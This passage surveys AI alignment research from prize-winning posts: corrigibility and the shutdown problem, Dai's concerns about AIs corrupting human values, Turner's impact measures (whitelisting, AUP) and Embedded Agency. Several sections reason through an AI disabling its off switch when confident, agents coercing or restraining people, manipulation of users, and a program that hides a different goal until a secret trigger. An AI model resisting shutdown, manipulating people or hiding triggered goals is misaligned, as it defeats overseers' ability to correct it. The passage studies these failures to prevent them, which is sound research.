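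Armstrong said that in practice the AI would need a model of how people tell preferences from irrationality. The AI would probably treat John as a "crazy basic human". Armstrong was hopeful because people mostly agree about what is irrational. Almost everyone thinks, for example, that drunk people reason worse and that irrelevant numbers should not influence an estimate. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with assumptions that most people share.

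Armstrong developed the scheme into a research agenda in 2019. In Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining preferences. The basic units were now "partial preferences", which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes as simple judgements that A is better than B, tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts these preferences by how abstract they are and combines them from the top down, and each level can change the procedure for the next.

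By 2022 Armstrong was working on what happens when those mental models stop fitting the world. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he compares this to physicists giving up the ether, the substance they had thought carried light, and having to extend their old results into a new framework. An AI would need to do the same with human goals when the concepts behind them broke down. This is close to the induction problem that the reader raised about Everitt and Hutter's paper.

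Language models have made it easier to supply shared assumptions, because they are first trained on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* cites this training as a reason to doubt that advanced AIs would want a world with almost nothing that people value. But a model can know what people consider irrational without acting on that knowledge, and the theorem still applies to anyone trying to infer the model's goals from its behaviour.

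### Corrigibility and Carey's award

If nobody can be sure that an AI has learned the right values, people need to be able to stop it and change it. A corrigible AI lets them do this. Corrigibility is different from sharing people's values, because an AI that perfectly understood someone's long-term interests might still take power away from them now to serve those interests better.

Most goals give an AI a reason to resist correction, because it can't achieve them once someone has switched it off. One response is to make the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks a plan is 60% likely to be worth 10 to its user and 40% likely to be worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2. If it lets the user switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it prefers to leave the switch alone.

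That reason can disappear as the AI becomes more confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that the plan is good, and the user always stops bad plans but also stops 15% of good ones by mistake. Going ahead is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while leaving the decision to the user is worth 0.95 × 0.85 × 10, or about 8.1. By its own estimate, the AI would do better to disable the switch, which the user needs most if the AI's confidence is misplaced.

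#### Planning as if nobody will interfere

A counterfactual approach changes how the AI plans rather than what it believes about its user. The AI chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to guard the button. It still shuts down if someone presses it. Everitt and Hutter analysed a similar agent that plans as if it will follow its present policy forever. This agent has no incentive to stop its designers from correcting its reward function, but it also has no incentive to protect that function from hackers. Armstrong had already listed this kind of ignorance as one of three ways to make an agent indifferent to interference.

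Carey's winning post, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev list as *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, was about repairing such an approach. One of several weaknesses in simple versions is that an AI that plans as if nobody will press the button will accept terrible bets about it. Suppose a bet wins 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 100 if someone does, and the true chance of a press is 10%. The expected result is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, but the AI counts only the gain of 1.

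Such an AI might also ignore the button but still resist anyone who tried to cut its power, unless its designers had told it to disregard that possibility too. Everitt and Hutter noticed that correcting the AI does not correct any helper programs it has built to pursue its goals.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* defends using counterfactuals for a simple stop button, but accepts that a critic's argument is a strong challenge to using them for anything more complicated.

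#### Where corrigibility stands

Researchers still disagree about how hard corrigibility is to achieve. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values as a whole, but he expects an AI to have great difficulty learning that core from human-labelled examples, because deferring to others is unnatural for a capable mind. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* defends MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult, but concedes that people are right to be suspicious of such confidence about something that has never happened.

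Formal work has made the disagreement more precise. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They show that an AI with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. They also analyse three earlier algorithms and one new one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button.

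Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the first complete formal solution for a version of the shutdown game in which the AI is unsure what its user wants. The agent has five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. This would stop the overconfident AI in the earlier example from disabling its off switch. The proof assumes the agent already has these goals, so developers would still need a way to train them into a real system.

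### Dai on AIs that corrupt human values

All these proposals rely on people as the final authority. Residents fill in the forms, the AI consults the opinions a person would form on reflection, and a user controls the switch. Dai's award covered *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, both about what happens if those people are unreliable.

Dai noted that machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make them go wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People may judge sensibly within a small range of situations and badly almost everywhere else.

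#### By accident and on purpose

The first neglected problem is that a well-meaning AI could corrupt its users' values by accident. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or invent pleasures more addictive than video games or social media. Even when honestly searching for what someone most wants, it could find options that exploit a weakness in their judgement. If someone asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

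The second problem is deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve other people, or nobody. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage, because manipulation has a clear measure of success: whether the target now believes or does what the attacker wants. An AI could easily learn from that. A defending AI would have to tell manipulation apart from useful information, a distinction that is much harder to define. It could cut its user off from everyone else, but that would also stop the user from learning anything. People with simple goals, or who think their goals are simple, would have a further advantage over people who are unsure what is right.

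In the other post, Dai argued that AI designers have a duty not to make such weaknesses worse and a chance to correct them, and warned that an aligned AI could speed up the wrong kinds of progress. Some alignment methods may work best on problems whose answers are easy to check, which would advance technology faster than philosophy. In Dai's example, several countries in a world without nuclear weapons each get an obedient AI that is brilliant at weapons design but only slightly better than people at everything else, and nuclear weapons arrive sooner even though nobody wanted them.

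One reader objected that an obedient AI would quickly learn whatever other skills its users needed. Dai accepted that this was a problem for the argument and suggested that AIs that are good at making agreements with each other might avoid the race.

#### Idealised people

Dai proposed giving the AI a final goal that depends on idealised people, such as detailed simulations of human brains living together in a safe, familiar environment. The AI could not run these simulations at first, so it would learn from real people as a substitute. If real people later became corrupted, the AI, once powerful enough, could work out its goals again from the idealised ones.

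A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI doubted that people in a safe environment would be better judges than people actually in the situation. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was acceptable until he tried it. Dai answered that idealised people could also choose to have such experiences, but only when they were ready. The researcher then withdrew the claim that real people deserved more trust.

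This exchange did not address one drawback of the proposal, which is that the AI would not be corrigible. Dai wanted it to resist any attempt by real people to change its final goal, since they might already be corrupted. If its designers had described the idealised people badly, nobody could correct the mistake. Dai acknowledged the tension but argued that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety, because a corrigible AI would also obey someone whose values another AI had corrupted. Christiano replied that an AI could be corrigible by an idealised person instead of a real one. Dai was not fully satisfied, because even idealised people might make mistakes.

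#### How serious the problem is

The same researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and this has worked well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out they sometimes fail in the same direction. Conspiracy theories and cults show that other people can already exploit this, and an AI would be better at it.

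Another commenter asked how values could be wrong at all if they are the standard an AI has to meet. Armstrong's liposuction example suggests an answer. The same person can reach opposite conclusions depending on which description they hear first, so at least one of those conclusions is a poor guide to what they value. But the example doesn't show which one, and solving Dai's problems requires knowing that.

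Few people disputed Dai's basic claim. Kosoy said she had already been working on a version of the problem in her posts on delegation, which deal with "corrupt states" where an advisor's judgement is no longer reliable. Christiano supported work on the problem but thought his own time was better spent on getting AIs to try to do what their users want. Dai was surprised that nobody had publicised such an obvious parallel before, and that researchers had mostly not responded to earlier attempts to discuss it.

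The subject has grown slowly since then. A later commenter pointed out that as people and AIs come to live together, it will get harder to work out what values people would have had without AI, and that the same change in values can be corruption under one moral view and improvement under another. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Human-AI Safety*, which lists both winning posts, was still labeled a "stub" seven years after they appeared. Dai also wrote two of the other posts near the top of its list.

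## Alexander Turner's two prizes for limiting side effects

Alexander Turner won two prizes for work on limiting the damage an AI does while its goal is still wrong. He won the first, in round three, for two posts about a method called whitelisting, and the second, in round four, for a post about its successor, Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP).

The usual example of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break. Designers can instead add an impact measure, a general penalty for changing the world, to whatever reward they have chosen. Turner saw it as an extra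 precaution that could not replace a good goal.

A crude impact measure that adds up how far every particle has moved penalises saving a vase as much as breaking one. Crude measures may also lead to offsetting, in which an agent rewarded for saving a vase collects the reward and then smashes the vase to return the world to the state it would otherwise have been in.

### Whitelisting

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Turner, who posted as TurnTrout, proposed that designers list the changes they accept and penalise an agent for all others. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so a list can permit turning shards into a vase without permitting the reverse. The agent could learn the list from videos of acceptable behaviour.

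1. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class, such as "vase" or "shards".
2. After acting, it estimates these probabilities again.
3. It adds up the probability that has moved between classes in ways the list doesn't allow.
4. It subtracts an amount proportional to this total from its reward.

Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability to an object being a vase and 5% to it being shards. After a collision, the probabilities are 10% and 90%, so 0.85 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the designer multiplies this by 2, the penalty is 1.7, which is more than the reward of 1 for delivering the box.

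Fixed classes are a rough way to describe objects, so Turner also outlined a version in which a learned model represents each object as a point, with similar objects close together. The penalty for a change from z₁ to z₂ is its distance from the nearest approved change:

minimum over approved changes of [d(z₁, approved start) + d(z₂, approved end)].

If the points lay on a line and the list allowed a change from 2 to 5, the penalty for a change from 2.5 to 7 would be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

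Turner tested the first version on 100 random grids of up to 5×5 squares, with some noise in how the agent recognised objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable noise levels, the whitelisting agent finished every grid without breaking a vase. The test was easy because the grids were tiny and the agent already had suitable object classes.

Turner's post also describes several ways the method could fail. Passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, since the drive is still a drive. The agent treats small shifts in probability as noise, so it could avoid the penalty by causing damage slowly. It might also start to represent a floor as separate tiles, then remove them one by one without registering any change to a floor.

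One reader asked how the agent would generalise from its list. If it may paint red tiles blue, it should probably be allowed to paint them yellow, but the same kind of generalisation could be dangerous in an AI that controls traffic lights. Turner had no solution to this.

### Clinginess

The most serious problem was what Turner called clinginess. The agent loses reward when anyone makes a change that isn't on the list, so it has a reason to stop people from making such changes. It might even put people and objects into protective stasis before starting its task.

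Abram Demski considered this the most damning failure. He thought adding a safeguard to an aligned AI should leave it aligned, but whitelisting would make such an AI try to reduce everyone's impact. He also worried that methods suited only to household robots would draw attention away from superintelligence. Turner replied that showing where a partial solution fails could help people see the harder problem. Demski later apologised for the tone of the criticism, saying it was a poor way to treat newcomers.

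Turner had developed whitelisting in his spare time as a student. After Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the results of round four, he said in a comment on them that Demski's criticism had prompted the second post.

#### Separating the agent's effects from other people's

That post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), is about how to penalise an agent only for what it causes. The obvious approach, comparing its plan with a world in which it does nothing, works for a single decision. But people react to what they see the agent do, and this approach would penalise the agent for their reactions too.

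Turner next imagined a comparison in which the agent does nothing, but people behave as if they had watched it carry out its plan. This comparison fails when the agent gives someone a new option. Suppose a person can break a vase only after the agent has pushed it to the left. In the imagined world the vase never moves, so it survives, and the agent takes the blame for the person's choice.

In Turner's final version, the agent simulates stopping just before and just after each action. It counts an effect only if the action adds it and the completed plan also produces it. The second condition excludes effects that the full plan would avoid, such as a vase breaking because the agent pushed it off a table and stopped before catching it.

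This removes the agent's reason to restrain people but gives it a reason to use them, since it isn't penalized for what they do. For example, an agent that wants a vase broken can threaten someone into breaking it. Turner could not find a way to distinguish a person acting at gunpoint from one reacting freely without making value judgements about acceptable influence. He concluded that impact measures face a trade-off, because penalizing an agent for people's actions may lead it to control them, while exempting those actions may lead it to cause damage through them.

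A commenter doubted the first half of this trade-off, arguing that putting people in stasis is itself a large effect, so a penalty for influencing them might make the agent leave them alone. The commenter also thought the step-by-step comparison would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Turner answered that the simulations continue indefinitely, so the breakage would count once, and admitted that the post had not made this clear before the deadline. The commenter added that in a vase factory the belt might carry the vase to the next stage of production, so the agent would need accurate knowledge of each belt. Turner agreed that this was a lot to ask.

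Mowshowitz and Slepnev were especially pleased with the amount of good discussion the two posts had generated.

### Attainable Utility Preservation

By September 2018, Turner had decided that the trade-off came from trying to count effects on the world. AUP instead measures how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve a range of goals. Making one paperclip hardly affects what else the agent can do, but turning the planet into paperclips leaves the agent with few other options.

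Turner first described the method in a very long post, where he later said he had tried to cover too much too quickly. The prize went to a shorter follow-up, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2018), and the paper it introduced. The main new result was that the method worked even with randomly generated goals.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the standard definition. Designers choose a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best to achieve that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

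penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

AUP reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / scale.

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent estimates how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals but doesn't pursue them.

#### A worked example

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with two rows of four squares. It starts on the second square of the top row, a vase stands on the third, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the fourth. It can walk through the vase in two moves or go around it along the bottom row in four. A reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward one time step earlier.

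Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every round it is met. The table shows how well the robot can achieve each goal after each of three possible first moves.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step into the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stand at the left end of the top row | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Stand at the right end of the top row | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
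| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 11.8 | 1.71 |

The scale is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for stepping into the vase is 0.67 × 11.8/27.1, or about 0.29, and the penalty for stepping down is about 0.04. Without penalties, the short route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.73, so the robot breaks the vase. With the penalties for every move, the short route is worth 0.54 and the detour 0.58, so the robot takes the detour.

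One of these goals is about the vase, but designers may not know which objects matter. A random goal gives every possible state of the grid its own score. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it affects most random goals too.

The penalty also applies when the agent becomes better at something. An agent about to be shut down can achieve far more by disabling the switch than by doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. Because AUP penalizes gains too, it is partly an attempt at corrigibility.

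#### Objections and replies

Several readers doubted that such an agent could do anything useful. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected a strong trade-off between preventing every catastrophe without relying on human values and leaving the agent able to do its job. A penalty high enough to stop all action would meet most of Turner's requirements for an impact measure. Turner's approach was to start with a very strict limit and relax it gradually until the agent did something useful. This works only if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour does.

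Another reader thought penalising gains could severely limit the agent. A shutdown switch might be a supervisor's instruction or just an obstacle the agent should remove, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Someone else asked whether an agent would seize control rather than let people put it in a box, since the box would reduce its abilities. Turner answered that the agent ends up in the box if it does nothing, so it gets no penalty for accepting the box and a heavy one for preventing it.

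The choice of auxiliary goals could also matter more than it seemed. One commenter imagined an agent that killed everyone and replaced them with robots that behaved the same way. Goals that depended only on people's behaviour might be just as easy to achieve afterwards.

Turner had offered a theorem that an action can't change how well the agent achieves its own goal without also changing the agent's ability to achieve some other goal. One reader found the proof unclear. Turner accepted that the theorem might not hold unless the auxiliary set contained every computable goal, a set no real agent could use.

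### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each with one possible side effect. The first was based on a puzzle from DeepMind (2017), in which an agent that takes the shortest path pushes a box into a corner and can't retrieve it. The agents had 20 steps to finish.

They compared AUP with ordinary Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. *Impact Regularization* describes relative reachability as preserving the AI's ability to reach many states of the world. They also changed one part of AUP at a time to see which parts mattered.

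| Test | Side effect to avoid | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Q-learning |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Q-learning |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Q-learning; relative reachability; AUP without planning; AUP compared with the starting state; AUP that counts only losses |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never having acted |
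| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. It passed the last two because it compares acting now with doing nothing now. If the comparison is with the starting state, a moving pallet counts as a change and the agent stops it, which is a form of clinginess. If the comparison is with a world where the agent never acted, a rescued vase keeps adding to the penalty for as long as it stays whole, so the agent puts it back on the belt.

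The off-switch test shows why the agent has to plan ahead. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward is worth 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The simple penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1. The full version simulates doing nothing for several steps, which would get the agent shut down, so the penalty for disabling the switch is much larger.

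By default, the agents used 30 random goals, but five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that being able to achieve one goal usually goes with being able to achieve many others. They also found that the agent never reached its goal if λ was above 1, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary ability to zero, so the agent's reward for doing so was 1 − λ.

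The full version had a perfect model of its surroundings, which a robot in an ordinary room would not have. The comparison is also weak evidence against relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues expected that method to pass every test if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains.

### A harder test in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Disturbing green patterns didn't affect its reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

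The researchers used one goal because estimating many random goals would have taken far too much training in such a large world. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers compared this agent with one trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

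| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy version) | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The result on the last task is the most impressive, because the world there keeps changing by itself. With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent usually earned no reward on that task. In two of the other tasks, where the patterns stayed still, the simpler penalty reduced side effects more than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward.

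These agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects, a smaller reduction than in the table. Side effects tended to increase as the number of levels increased, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which was hard to explain because more goals had helped on the small grids. Stronger penalties eventually made the agent stop moving, a problem Shah had expected. AUP shapes only an agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still cause serious damage while it is learning.

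### Turner's later view and recent use

Turner came to think that the central danger was an AI gaining power, and saw AUP as a way to remove its incentive to do so. AUP reduces an agent's reward when it becomes better able to achieve its own goal. This gives the agent less reason to take control from people, even if nobody has specified what people value. In the 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner asks whether people can build capable agents with limited impact before they know how to align them fully.

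Turner also became less hopeful about using the method in practice. In a discussion with other researchers, he broadly agreed with their pessimism about impact measures as a safeguard, but still thought the research helped to explain why agents seek power. His website now has a warning above the prize-winning posts on whitelisting and AUP that they treat reward as a statement of the agent's goal. Turner now considers this a serious misconception, because reward mainly determines how training changes an AI. A penalty might therefore make an agent behave cautiously in training without making it want to limit its impact.

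Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point to three practical limits of AUP: it requires designers to estimate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, gives them no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their method keeps the basic form of Turner's penalty but applies it to language-model agents, using scores from a group of overseers in place of auxiliary goals.

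## The Embedded Agency sequence and the short essays of round two

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both of MIRI, won the other first prize in round four for Embedded Agency, a sequence of posts from late 2018. The sequence explains why standard theories of rational choice don't fit a machine that is part of the world it acts on. Garrabrant had already won $4,000 in round two for four short posts, and the sequence links to one of them. Alex Zhu won $1,000 in round two for a group of short essays.

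### Agents outside and inside the world

Standard theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons, the game responds in a fixed way, and nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of the sequence, such an agent can model its environment in every detail and never needs to reason about itself. AIXI, the ideal agent that Kosoy criticised in her agenda, is one example.

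A robot has none of these advantages. It is smaller than the world, so a complete model of the world won't fit inside it. It also has to predict its own hardware, which it can modify or break. There may be no clean boundary between the robot's outputs and the environment. Demski and Garrabrant divided the resulting difficulties into four areas, which they saw as different views of a single problem.

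### Decision theory: the five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It may take the $5 even though it knows its own source code and the rules of the situation.

Suppose the agent runs the following program:

- Search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take $5, I receive x, and if I take $10, I receive y".
- If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take $5.
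- Otherwise, take $10.

In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if X never happens, the statement counts as true, whatever Y is. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I receive $5, and if I take $10, I receive $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will then find a proof of S, or of some other sentence with x greater than y, so it will take $5.
2. It receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
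3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of S is also true, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's logic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it can prove this statement.
5. Löb's theorem says that a logical system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. S therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds one and takes $5.

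The agent's logic is correct. It takes $5, so the statement about receiving $0 is true in the logical sense. But the agent needed to know what would have happened if it had taken the $10, and a logical "if" doesn't provide that.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. To calculate the expected reward given that it takes $10, the agent has to divide by the probability that it takes $10. An agent certain it will take $5 would be dividing by zero.

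One way to block this particular argument is to require the agent to take any action it proves it won't take, so that it can never safely rule one out. Another is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that every action has a nonzero probability. But random actions can be poor evidence about deliberate ones, as they were for futarchy in Newcomb's problem.

### Embedded world-models: a coin the agent can't describe

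Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world usually can't meet this condition.

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, heads could easily lead by 100. The agent would then favour the second hypothesis by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, although both hypotheses are wrong. If tails later led by 100, it would become just as confident in the first hypothesis, and it would keep switching between the two however much data it saw.

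The agent also has to model itself and other agents like it. If two agents try to predict each other, each one's model has to include the other's model of it, and so on. Even a single agent may lack the computing power to work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs a way to be uncertain about facts of pure mathematics.

### Robust delegation: the button nobody presses

Robust delegation is about handing a task to something more capable, such as a successor or a later version of oneself. The procrastination paradox shows what can go wrong if an agent trusts its later self too easily.

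An agent earns 1 point if it presses a button on any day, however late, and it presses only if it can't prove that a later version of itself will. It assumes that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a still later one will, so today's version concludes that a later version will press it and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

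An agent that trusts itself too little has the opposite problem, since it can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does. Mennen's chain of successively weaker systems lies between too much self-trust and too little, and its last agent has to press the button itself.

Demski and Garrabrant also placed Goodhart's law in this area. A person who gives a powerful AI a proxy to pursue is delegating too, and all four failures in Garrabrant's taxonomy can result.

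### Subsystem alignment: a program that passes every test

An agent's parts can also work against each other. This is most likely when one part comes from a search that its designers don't fully understand. The usual example is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

Suppose developers test many programs and keep the one with the highest score. One candidate pursues the developers' goal. Another has a different goal but behaves perfectly until it receives the factors of a certain enormous number. The developers can't factor the number, so they can't include this trigger in a test, and both programs get the same score. This is Garrabrant's treacherous turn again, but here the developers never intended to build an agent with goals of its own. They might be able to tell the programs apart by inspecting them, if they could understand what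 they found.

### How the sequence fared

LessWrong users voted the sequence's opening post into first place in their review of 2018 posts. The results came out in January 2020.

Critics have mainly doubted that the puzzles matter for real AI, since companies train neural networks and a language model is unlikely to turn down $10 because of Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant didn't expect that either. They closed the sequence by explaining that they studied the puzzles because they were confused about how agents work and wanted to resolve the confusion before anyone built a very powerful agent. This answers the literal objection, but it makes progress hard to measure, because solving a puzzle may not remove much of the confusion.

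A later critic of agent foundations complained that none of its results made its goal feel any closer, but conceded that nobody had shown the goal to be impossible. The critic wanted someone to try to refute the programme properly, and either succeed or find a new direction in the attempt. Another reader at first rejected the idea that mathematics and philosophy could be enough without experiments. If a theorem had a surprising implication for all agents, including humans, this reader thought researchers should test it on humans to make sure they weren't fooling themselves.

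Formal progress has been clearest on embedded world-models. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism addresses the problem in the coin example by letting the agent assume only that the chance of heads lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues addressed the problem of agents that model each other. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents that are uncertain which member of the class they face. Real computers can only approximate these agents.

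In robust delegation, later work on reward models and heavy-tailed errors has made parts of Goodhart's law precise. Research on subsystem alignment has mostly been experimental, because researchers can now train language models and look for unintended goals in them. The five-and-ten problem has several partial repairs, but even together they don't give a general account of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

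### Garrabrant's four round-two posts

Garrabrant told the judges that writing the *Goodhart Taxonomy* for round one "jump started me writing publicly" and led to all the posts that followed. So the first round probably had some effect on the entry that won the second, even though Garrabrant already worked in the field.

Garrabrant noticed that the four posts' LessWrong scores were in exactly the reverse order of how important the posts seemed to him. *Robustness to Scale* scored highest, but Garrabrant thought *Knowledge is Freedom* was the most important. Mowshowitz and Slepnev described each post as "a small but noticeable step forward".

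#### Robustness to Scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant asked whether a plan for safe AI would still work if the system became more or less capable. There are three cases:

- **Scaling up:** a designer may expect an AI to do a task in a certain way, but a smarter AI finds a disastrous way that nobody thought of. One check is to imagine that the system fully maximises whatever it is optimising.
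- **Scaling down:** suppose an AI does only what its predictions of people would approve of. If the predictions are slightly wrong and the AI builds many of them on top of each other, the errors can multiply until it is pursuing what looks like a random goal. It should at least fail gracefully.
- **Relative scale:** one part of an AI proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them. If the proposer becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

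Garrabrant thought AI was near the start of a steep rise in capabilities, so large differences could appear quickly. But he didn't insist that every design pass all three tests. Developers might have to rely on a fragile system and take care not to push it too far.

The third case has since appeared in experiments, including the work on debate training described earlier.

Another researcher was less concerned about scaling down, because developers can measure whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The researcher thought measurements could also settle many questions of relative scale. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought*, written in 2022 at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues for more concern about scaling down. Its author had immediately seen the value of robustness to scaling up but needed years to appreciate robustness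 to scaling down.

The post's main success was its vocabulary. Looking back on it, one reader said they used its terms "all the time", and another had made the question of scale a standard test for alignment proposals. A third thought the idea was one of the best explanations of why MIRI's style of research was useful, but wasn't sure anybody had learned it from the post.

#### Sources of Intuitions and Data on AGI

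Nobody in 2018 could run experiments on a superintelligent AI. *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* compares four substitutes that researchers can study:

| Substitute | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | Fast experiments with plenty of data | Hard to understand, and much weaker than a superintelligence |
| Individual humans | Highly intelligent, and familiar from the inside | Hard to modify, and tempting to treat as a model for every mind |
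| Groups, including evolution | Their parts and communication are easier to see | Often don't act much like agents |
| Abstract models such as AIXI | Can describe systems far smarter than any that exist | May need impossible resources, and may not apply to real systems |

Garrabrant considered groups the worst of the four substitutes but wanted researchers to learn from all of them. Machine learning systems have become much more capable since 2018, which has reduced their main weakness.

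Several readers objected to counting evolution as a group. One argued that people have social instincts about human groups that don't help them understand evolution or insect colonies. Garrabrant agreed that a category for other optimisation processes would have been better, but didn't consider the classification important.

A more substantial objection was that researchers should distrust any result from an abstract model that the other three sources don't confirm. Garrabrant replied that abstract models mostly give upper limits on what AI could do, while the other sources mostly give lower limits. If the limits are far apart, he argued, researchers should be very uncertain rather than throw out the upper limit.

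#### Don't Condition on No Catastrophes

Forecasters often ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, assuming civilisation doesn't collapse first. In *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, Garrabrant showed that the answer to this question differs from the one most people have in mind.

In the post's example, Alice thinks AGI would arrive at a random time in the next 100 years if nothing else intervened, and she thinks the same of a nuclear war that would end civilisation. Whichever comes first prevents the other. If Alice ignores the possibility of war, her median date for AGI is 50 years away.

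Conditioning on no earlier war gives a much earlier date, because AGI is more likely to come first if it comes soon. Measuring time in centuries, the probability that AGI has arrived by time t, given that it comes before the war, is

2t − t².

This reaches one half at t = 1 − 1/√2, or about 29 years. Garrabrant gave the median as 33 years, which is actually the mean, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

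Garrabrant suggests that the forecaster instead imagine a random future. If that future ends in nuclear war after, say, 40 years, the forecaster replaces it with another in which neither nuclear war nor AGI happens in the first 40 years, and repeats this until AGI comes first. For Alice, this method gives the original median of 50 years.

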